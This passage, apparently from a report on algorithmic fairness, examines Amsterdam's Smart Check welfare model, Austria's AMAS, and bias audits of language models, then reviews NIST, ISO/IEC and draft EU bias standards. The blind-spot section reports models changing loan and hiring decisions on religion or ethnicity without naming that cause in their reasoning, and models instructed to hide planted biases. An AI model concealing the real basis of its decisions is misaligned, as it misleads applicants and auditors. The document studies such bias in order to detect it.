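| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If a correction had lowered the non-Dutch figure on the city's measure to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

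The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before deploying a model. The caseworkers' errors disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

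The developers then reweighed the training data by label and by whether a person's nationality was Western. On the past applications, this removed most of the gap between the two nationality groups. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model less fair to parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that women with a migration background might still be worse off, because the correction addressed only nationality.

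Before the pilot, internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and that there would be fewer unnecessary investigations. These claims came from tests on past data, but the city presented them as advantages of the new procedure. They were still in the entry after its last update in September 2025, alongside the status "Out of use".

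**The pilot.** In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse from June to August. The bias had changed direction:

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model, past applications | About equal | Men |
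| Reweighed model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, since suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

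The two accounts disagree about how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse's description of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so a direct comparison was no longer possible. If Lighthouse is right, the city compared the model's results with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, and differences between the two groups of applicants could have affected the comparison.

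In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about one more year to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

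### What Smart Check's outcome data can show

The city's measure of fairness is practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged. The pilot could therefore show which groups had the most investigations that found nothing. This evidence is useful because these investigations are harmful in themselves.

The pilot could not show how many problems the model missed in each group, because investigators looked only at applications that the model or a member of staff had referred to them, which made the outcomes selective labels. In Lighthouse's figures, an unflagged application counts as correctly left alone if caseworkers agreed that it needed no investigation. The false positive rates in the table above therefore rely on the judgement of caseworkers as well as investigators.

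The investigators' own decisions can also hide bias, and reweighing cannot correct the wrong labels that result. Suppose the model flags 100 people from each of two equally large groups, and 50 of those flagged in each group have made a serious mistake. The investigators judge the first group correctly, but in the second they also treat ten trivial slips as serious. The records then contain 50 wrong flags for the first group and only 40 for the second. The model appears to treat the second group better, although the investigators treated ten of its members too harshly.

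Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

Other possible causes are a change in the mix of applicants since 2021, an excessive correction, and stricter investigation of some groups. The pilot's totals cannot separate these causes. The city could have learned more by having reviewers examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without knowing their scores.

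Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, some results did not exactly match the originals, although Lighthouse found them substantively the same.

### The Austrian job-seeker model

Corrections looked more successful in a study of AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service developed to predict who would find work. It gave people with good prospects less support, so the harmful mistake was to predict that someone would find a job when they would not. Critics objected that the main published model gave women and people without EU citizenship lower scores. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and the employment service challenged the decision in court.

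Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published formula. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014. The outcome was whether each person worked for at least 90 days in the seven months after registering. They also trained a new model on 70% of the records, tried several corrections, and tested everything on the remaining 30%.

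In the table, precision is the share of people predicted to find work who did find it. The gaps are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. A false positive is someone wrongly predicted to find work, who gets less support as a result.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Gap in share predicted to find work | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian model | 67% | 50% | 19 | 19 |
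| Austrian model, adjusted for equalized odds | 64% | 38% | 2 | 4 |
| New model | 69% | 55% | 30 | 23 |
| New model, reweighed | 66% | 48% | 10 | 9 |
| New model, features altered to hide sex | 64% | 43% | 9 | 6 |
| New model, trained under a fairness constraint | 66% | 49% | 12 | 0 |
| New model, adjusted for equalized odds | 65% | 45% | 3 | 3 |

Every correction reduced the gaps. Among these young people, women were more likely than men to find work, by nine percentage points in the test data. The uncorrected models exaggerated this difference, which made them more likely to deny support to women who needed it.

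Achterhold and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy tolerable, but the models were weak to begin with. Only about a third of the test group found work, so predicting that nobody would find a job would also have been about 67% accurate. Adjusting the Austrian model for equalized odds nearly closed the gaps in error rates, but it made the harmful mistake, wrongly predicting that someone would find work, more common overall. Among people who didn't find work, the rate of this mistake rose from 7% to 11%.

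The test group had only about 200 people, and the Austrian model predicted that around 20 of them would find work, which is too few to say which correction is best. The evidence that the model lost precision is stronger. Its documentation reported a precision of 73%, but the researchers found about 50% both in the test group and among all 678 people. They tested the model on new people without retraining it, and the result, like those of the imaging studies, shows that a model's documented performance may not carry over to another population.

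The corrections to the new model had an easier test than Smart Check's, because the new model's training and test records came from the same survey. Employment records are more objective than an investigator's opinion, but earlier decisions influenced them too. Caseworkers may have given some of these people support that helped them find a job, so a person recorded as finding work may have needed that help. The study also didn't measure how long jobs lasted beyond the 90 days, and its authors suggest that women may have taken more short-term work.

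### Is the human decision the right comparison?

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city itself had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision, and that the old process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had never tried to correct systematically. On this view, a city should use a biased model if it is less biased than the people it replaces, because rejecting it for not being perfectly fair could leave applicants worse off.

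Anke van der Vliet sat on the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city. She agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always pointed this out, but she did not think this justified the algorithm. In 2022 the council had asked the city to stop the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Others objected that software makes mistakes harder to challenge, because officials can use it to avoid responsibility. These objections would still apply even if the model made slightly fewer errors than caseworkers.

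Besides the human decision, the alternatives to a model include a different algorithm or a simple rule. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. In a study of the Flemish employment service cited by Achterhold and colleagues, Desiere and Struyven compared a profiling algorithm with a simple rule for identifying people at risk of long-term unemployment. The algorithm was more accurate, but its false positive rates differed more between groups, such as people of Belgian and non-Belgian origin.

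An organisation deciding whether to replace human decisions with a model's needs to compare the two, using outcomes that don't come from the people being compared. If caseworkers decide which unflagged applications were sound, the problems they overlook will not appear in the data. A fairer trial would randomly assign new applications to the model or to caseworkers, and have the same independent reviewers examine a sample from each group, including unflagged applications.

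In Amsterdam, the available evidence did not favour the model, even by the more lenient standard. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. It also led to more investigations but was no better at choosing whom to investigate.

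## Language models trained on data nobody can inspect in full

Amsterdam could not tell why Smart Check's bias had reversed, even though the model had only 15 inputs. A large language model, by contrast, learns from much of the public web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and some filtering. Outsiders cannot check such data for errors, and even the developer cannot read it all.

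A language model's uses are also open-ended. The same model may screen CVs in one office and write children's stories in another, so no single fairness metric suits all its uses. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore calls for information about where a system comes from and how people will use it, and for tests with different designs and inputs, instead of setting a target such as the four-fifths rule.

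Developers mostly correct these models with further training, in which people or other models compare several answers to the same prompt and the model is trained to give the preferred kind more often. This works well against openly offensive answers. But bias is often a difference between the answers to two prompts, such as two applicants' CVs, and a rater who sees only one of the prompts cannot notice it.

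### An early warning from word vectors

Before today's models, many language programs represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. The vectors picked up stereotypes. For example, "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's bias by how far its vector pointed along the line from "she" to "he", and removed that component from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition.

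*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the bias remained after the gender component was removed. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and the first is the gender component. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.6). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by Bolukbasi's measure, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

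"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two methods of removing gender bias from word vectors. For each method, a computer sorted the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender into two clusters. With the first method, which corrected the vectors after training, the clusters matched the words' original gender lean 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% afterwards. With the second, which changed how the vectors were trained, the figure fell from 100% to 85.6%. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the corrected words could also predict the original lean of 4,000 others, with 89% accuracy for the first method and 97% for the second.

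A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men. The corrections had looked successful because their developers tested them with the same measure they had used to remove the bias.

### Dialect as a hint about race

Researchers distinguish two kinds of bias in language models. Stated bias appears when a prompt asks directly about a group, while unstated bias appears when the prompt only hints at the group or asks an indirect question. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for unstated bias against speakers of African American English in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

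They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. "I be so happy", for instance, became "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For each word $x$, they compared the two versions of every tweet:

$$q(x) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{dialect version})}{P(x \mid \text{standard version})}$$

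If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A positive average means the model associates the word with the dialect. The researchers repeated the test with unpaired tweets because people who speak differently often also talk about different things.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The words GPT-4 favoured most were all positive, such as "passionate" and "intelligent", when the prompt asked about African Americans explicitly, but all negative, such as "suspicious" and "aggressive", when the prompt contained African American English without mentioning race. The stereotypes prompted by dialect alone were more negative than any about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

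Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers to death. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence of an association in the models rather than estimates of harm.

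Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human preferences, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For words associated with African American English, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be chance. The researchers' explanation is that most people recognise open racism and so train it out, while few notice prejudice against a dialect. This is plausible, though the two models may have differed in other ways as well.

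### The same tweets with later models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three gave the standard versions better ratings on almost every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately. They were largest for traits closely related to language, such as articulation, where the average difference was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations.

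The bias grew when the models rated both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's differences increased by 52% on average. In some other versions of Llama, the side-by-side format did not consistently increase the bias. The format matters for hiring because employers often want to rank applicants. But the test may exaggerate how much dialect would affect a real ranking, because these pairs differed only in dialect and real applicants differ in many ways.

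Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that stated bias was milder. But the earlier study, by Hofmann and colleagues, asked for opinions about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a text and asked for a rating of that text. Training a model to speak well of a group may not stop it from giving lower ratings to text in that group's dialect.

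### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists measure implicit bias by timing how quickly people pair words, such as women's names with words about family. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a written task in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The model receives two group words, such as "girl" and "boy", and is instructed to write one of them next to each word in a shuffled list.

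In one typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them in science, engineering or mathematics. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts one:

$$\frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no bias. With "black" and "white" as the group words, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, using 33,600 prompts in total, and found bias on 19 of the stereotypes.

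People disagree about what such tests measure in humans, and a model that has learned which words go together in text might not act on those associations. So Bai and colleagues also had the models make decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but the association scores helped to predict them.

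In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave newer models the word task for 15 of these stereotypes. They tested whether a model shows less bias when it first writes out its reasoning, as many now do by default.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
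| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the newer models were still clearly biased. Reasoning cut the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by more than two thirds but barely changed those of the other two. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause there. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations between words unrelated to social groups, which suggests that it helps by letting a model detect a sensitive topic and apply its safety training. A model might also recognise a well-known test, in which case its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

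### What a near-perfect benchmark score shows

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used test of stated bias. It has 58,492 questions covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion, and two combinations of them. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes its format. Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". For example, the text might mention an older and a younger applicant for a programming job, and the question might ask which of them is bad with computers. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype.

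Both versions are necessary, because a model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on the ambiguous questions and be useless. A model that does well on both doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes when asked directly and given "unknown" as an option. This result matters because a model that failed would be unsafe for many purposes.

A high BBQ score is much weaker evidence of low bias on other tasks. GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly in Bai and colleagues' test, but it also showed the biases in word associations and job recommendations described above. The correct answer to the ambiguous questions is "unknown", which isn't an option when an employer asks for the best five of 50 CVs. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' BBQ scores with the bias in text they wrote after similar ambiguous openings. In English the two were unrelated, and in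 Korean the models with better scores tended to write slightly more biased text. The questions have also been public since 2022, so a model may have been trained on them.

The leading laboratories use BBQ and a few other tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation, of "first-person fairness", or fairness to the person using the chatbot. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a study that tested for this kind of fairness by checking whether answers change with the user's name. It covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups. OpenAI acknowledges that the study dealt mainly with English and that not all users tell the chatbot their name.

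OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. The Decoder reports that the company found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and detected bias in fewer than 0.01% of real responses. These figures depend on OpenAI's definition of political bias, which it developed mainly for American users.

None of these tests has a model choose between job applicants. First-person fairness doesn't cover them either, because the user is the recruiter.

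### Does the training carry over to CVs?

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models as recruiters. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a first interview, without writing out any reasoning.

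Only the pairs in which the two answers differ affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates was

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval was 1.8 to 2.4 points. In a field experiment with real American employers, the gap had been 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. The table gives some of the results, including a similar test with men's and women's names. A negative number means the model favoured Black-sounding or women's names.

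| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think that training on preferred answers first made models overcorrect, and that better methods later brought them closer to neutral. The results for the OpenAI models fit this explanation, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after this training. They consider a gap in either direction unfair because nobody should be rejected for their name.

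An average can also hide decisions that depended on the name. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Its answers for the two names differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. In about 2,180 of these it accepted only the Black-sounding name, and in about 1,460 only the white-sounding one. If those two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but thousands of decisions would still have depended on the name. An auditor should therefore report both the gap and the share of pairs with different answers.

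Something in the newer models' training seems to affect how they treat names on CVs, an obvious place to look for racism. Kondapally and colleagues tested more directly whether a correction carries over from one task to another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect version of each tweet the same ratings as the standard version. The differences between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, as in its training, but when it rated the two versions side by side, they shrank for four traits and grew for eight. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants would therefore need to test it on ranking.

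### Finding a bias nobody thought of

All of these researchers decided in advance what to test. In *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2024) asked ChatGPT for a story about the careers of two friends, one tall and one short. The tall friend became a firefighter and the short one a primary school teacher. A single story is weak evidence of bias, but few auditors would have thought to check for height.

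Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. Their method looks for things that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't give as a reason when it writes out its reasoning:

1. Sort the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and take three from each. Show these 30 to a second language model, without the first model's decisions, and ask which characteristics might influence a decision.
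2. For each suggestion, have a language model write two versions of an application, one with the characteristic and one without it. Discard the suggestion if the edits also change other things.
3. Give both versions to the model under test and count how often its decision changes in each direction. Start with about 200 applications and double the number each round, dropping suggestions that are unlikely to produce a clear result.
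4. Where the decision changed, check whether the model gave the characteristic as a reason. Discard the suggestion if it did so in more than 30% of cases.
5. Report what is left if the effect is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of suggestions tested.

Like Alavi's search for shortcuts in pictures, this method edits the input. If the edit changes only what it was meant to change, it must have caused any consistent change in the decisions.

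The researchers tried this on seven models with CVs, loan applications and university applications. In one case, they added a sentence about religion to a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, calling the same debts acceptable. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

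The search found the biases that other researchers had already found by hand. The effects it reported for gender and race all favoured women and minorities, as did those in most of Gao and colleagues' newer models. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 points. Karvonen and Marks had earlier studied the same CVs and found effects of 6 to 12 points. They also found that the effects are smaller when a model writes out its reasoning.

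It also found biases that the earlier study had missed. One model, QwQ-32B, was four points more likely to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Three models favoured loan applicants with good English, by two to five points, and two favoured applications in a formal tone, by three to four. Neither good English nor a formal tone shows that someone can repay a loan, and both biases could disadvantage immigrants.

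To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to be biased and not to disclose it. The search detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. As in other planted-bias tests, though, the researchers chose the biases. The search can find only biases that the second language model suggests, and two models trained on similar web pages may miss the same ones.

Step 4 also makes the method unsuitable as a complete fairness audit. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes as a point in their favour, so the search discarded most effects of ethnicity. An applicant who loses a place because of ethnicity is harmed just as much if the model mentions it. A bank or university that wants to know about every bias should leave this step out.

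### Testing without the training data

Language models are in one way easier to audit than the systems in earlier sections. The auditor, who writes the applications and chooses the names, doesn't need access to the training data, true outcomes or records of anyone's ethnicity. The auditor also avoids the problem of selective labels by getting the model's decision on both versions of every application.

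Matched prompts also take little effort to run. The field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied involved sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Their own racial audit collected 48,048 decisions from each model, and an employer could run a similar audit on its own vacancies whenever its supplier changes the model. The audit should use the same instructions and format as in real use, because whether a model reasons first, and whether it sees applicants one at a time or together, made a large difference in the studies above.

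But matched prompts test only whether a model treats the same application differently when one detail changes. A language model that has learned to penalize unusual careers, like the assessors in the running example, would do so under any name, so an audit that swaps names would find no gap. If unusual careers are more common in group B, the model would still reject more of that group's qualified people. An auditor who swapped careers instead would see the decisions change, but judging whether that change is unfair takes evidence about how well people with unusual careers do the job, which neither the model nor its training data can supply.

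## What standards and laws say about remaining bias

A company that has tested a model as well as it can must still decide whether any remaining bias is small enough. Several standards bodies have published guidance on this decision, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to make it for some uses of AI. Unlike the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, these documents set no maximum gap between groups. They mostly require the developer to choose a limit, justify it and test the model against it.

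### Why NIST considers technical remedies insufficient

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and supports technical standards, but it doesn't regulate companies. Its main document on AI bias is Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system, and that no existing practice is a complete solution, even when combined with others. They drew on a literature review, a workshop and public comments. Lin and colleagues' proof that data alone cannot show which features to trust is a stronger reason to reach the same conclusion.

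The document divides bias into three categories. Statistical and computational bias arises when a sample doesn't represent the population or when an algorithm handles the data badly. Systemic bias comes from an institution's rules and habits, which can favour some groups even if no one is consciously prejudiced. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as giving too much weight to evidence that confirms what they already believe.

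A hiring model could be affected by all three kinds of bias. For example, a company might recruit through a professional network with few members from group B, and so have too few records from that group to train an accurate model. Its managers might also accept the model's rejections without reading the CVs. More data from group B would help make the model more accurate, but it would not change how the company recruits or whether managers read the CVs.

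Schwartz and colleagues think organisations concentrate on technical fixes partly out of a belief that the right code can solve any problem. Developers also tend to start from whatever data is available and adapt their questions to it. Bias can arise even without any error in the data. In one of the document's examples, advertisers wanted women to see adverts for jobs in science and engineering, but the system that placed the adverts minimised cost, so the women never saw them.

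Under US disability law, an employer can treat a disabled applicant unlawfully even if disabled and non-disabled applicants pass its test at the same rate. For example, if a timed typing test rejects an applicant who writes by dictating to a computer, the employer may have to offer a different test. Lawyers call this kind of exclusion "screen out", and comparing group averages may not reveal it.

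The document also doesn't treat human oversight as the solution, since people who know about their biases may still be unable to control them. It recommends asking at the start whether the task needs AI, and involving the people whom the system will affect. It also recommends that, before release, the developer list the sources of bias it has found and what it did about them, and check that the system stays within limits set in advance. It doesn't suggest what those limits should be. Following the document is voluntary and is no defence in court.

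US federal policy has moved away from addressing bias since 2025. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the broader guide that includes Special Publication 1270. Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order cannot repeal, so US employers still have a legal reason to look for gaps between groups.

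### Reports, specifications and standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and only some contain requirements. A technical report gives information only. A technical specification can set requirements on a subject that is still developing. A full international standard can also set requirements, and it reflects wider agreement. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. All of them are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory.

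The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), describes ways to measure and treat bias at every stage from data collection to use. CEN-CENELEC published the European edition under the same title in 2023. A company can take metrics from the report, but it contains no requirements, so a claim to "comply with TR 24027" means very little.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is a technical specification that builds on the report and turns many of its ideas into requirements. It covers models that sort people into categories or predict a number. CEN approved the European edition in October 2024 "for provisional application", initially for three years. Until CEN's members decide whether to convert it into a European standard, countries may keep national standards that conflict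 with it.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, sets out a process in which an organisation identifies the people a system may affect, checks whether the data represent them, assesses the risks of bias and watches for changes after release. The organisation records its decisions in a "bias profile", which an auditor can check. However, an organisation can follow the whole process and still have a model whose results differ widely between groups.

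### What ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires

The final draft of TS 12791, on which ISO and IEC members voted between June and September 2024, contains the most detailed of the international requirements. An organisation must document how it collected and labelled its data and, where appropriate, evaluate how inaccurate the data are for each group. It must also consider what unintended effects a proxy label could have. A hospital that followed this requirement would have had to ask whether medical cost was a fair proxy for illness.

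The draft requires the organisation to set and justify numerical limits on errors, such as a maximum false positive rate, before it evaluates the system. Otherwise, a developer who had already measured a seven-point gap could decide that eight points is acceptable. The developer can still choose eight points at the start, however. If accuracy differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

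Testing has three parts. The organisation examines the training data, then tests the model, then tests the whole system, including how people use its output where that is appropriate. It must use separate test data and compare accuracy between groups. It must also try extreme inputs from each group at risk. Each of these tests can find some problems and miss others:

| Requirement | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
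|---|---|---|
| Check that the data represent the expected population | A group that is much rarer in the data than in a census | People who differ from those in the data in ways nobody recorded |
| Measure data quality for each group at risk | More missing values or less consistent labels in one group | Mistakes on which all the assessors agree |
| Compare accuracy between groups | A gap in measured error rates | A gap that errors in the labels hide |
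| Test extreme inputs for each group at risk | Failures on unusual members of a known group | Failures in a group nobody has identified |

The draft acknowledges some of these limits, including that checks for selection bias cannot be exhaustive because they are "limited by the knowledge of the evaluator". It also warns that measuring unwanted bias numerically is usually impractical, that developers cannot anticipate every situation in which people will use a system, and that a correction can fail or make the bias worse. Developers should not assume that labels made by people are good. An organisation must therefore decide in advance when it will repeat its tests, and should reassess any system it moves to a new population.

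Companies that buy a model or a dataset depend on what the supplier tells them. The draft requires data suppliers to disclose where the data came from and the results of their quality checks, including how often different annotators agreed. A supplier that cannot legally disclose something must state how much it is withholding and why. A company that buys a language model to sort CVs would struggle to get this information because the leading developers describe their training data only briefly.

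The draft suggests raising the decision threshold so that more people get a positive outcome. This works if a high score leads to rejection, as with a score for default risk. If the model selects people with high scores, it has the opposite effect. For generative AI, the draft recommends BBQ and similar benchmarks, which are weak evidence about tasks such as hiring. It also recommends switching the demographic details in a prompt, which tests the decision itself. Gao and colleagues did this with applicants' names.

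### The draft European standard on bias

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project began in November 2024 and covers bias from the data and from design choices, such as which algorithm to use. The scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the companies that develop and use a system help define which biases it covers.

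Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the version that CEN and CENELEC opened for public comment in October 2026. A provider would have to:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability and age.
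2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerances for error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's outputs. Testing what happens to people in the real world is only recommended.
5. Put all of this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise every metric at once. The provider still chooses the metric, and that choice can decide whether the model passes, so two companies could test the same model properly and reach opposite conclusions. In the running example, the true positive rates are equal between groups, the selection rates differ by six percentage points, and the share of selected people who are qualified differs by seven. With a tolerance of five points, the model passes if the provider chooses equal opportunity and fails if it chooses demographic parity or predictive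 parity.

According to Napolitano, the draft also requires the provider to prove that the system is acceptable. Many fairness tests instead presume that a model is fair unless they find a significant difference, so an unfair model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose a provider tolerates a ten-point gap in true positive rates and tests 50 qualified people from group A and 40 from group B. The model selects 40 people from group A (80%) and 28 from group B (70%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 28 points. A conventional test finds no significant difference, so the model passes. If the provider must show that the gap is within ten points, the model fails because the interval includes gaps as large as 28 points.

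The running example has 500 and 400 qualified people in the two groups. If the measured rate is 80% in both, the interval is about −5 to 5 points and the model passes either way. But if assessors misrecorded another 100 qualified people in group B as unqualified, the true gap could be as large as 16 points. Reversing the burden of proof protects people when a provider tests too few cases, but not when the labels are wrong. The provider would need to recheck some of the outcomes or allow for possible errors when calculating the interval.

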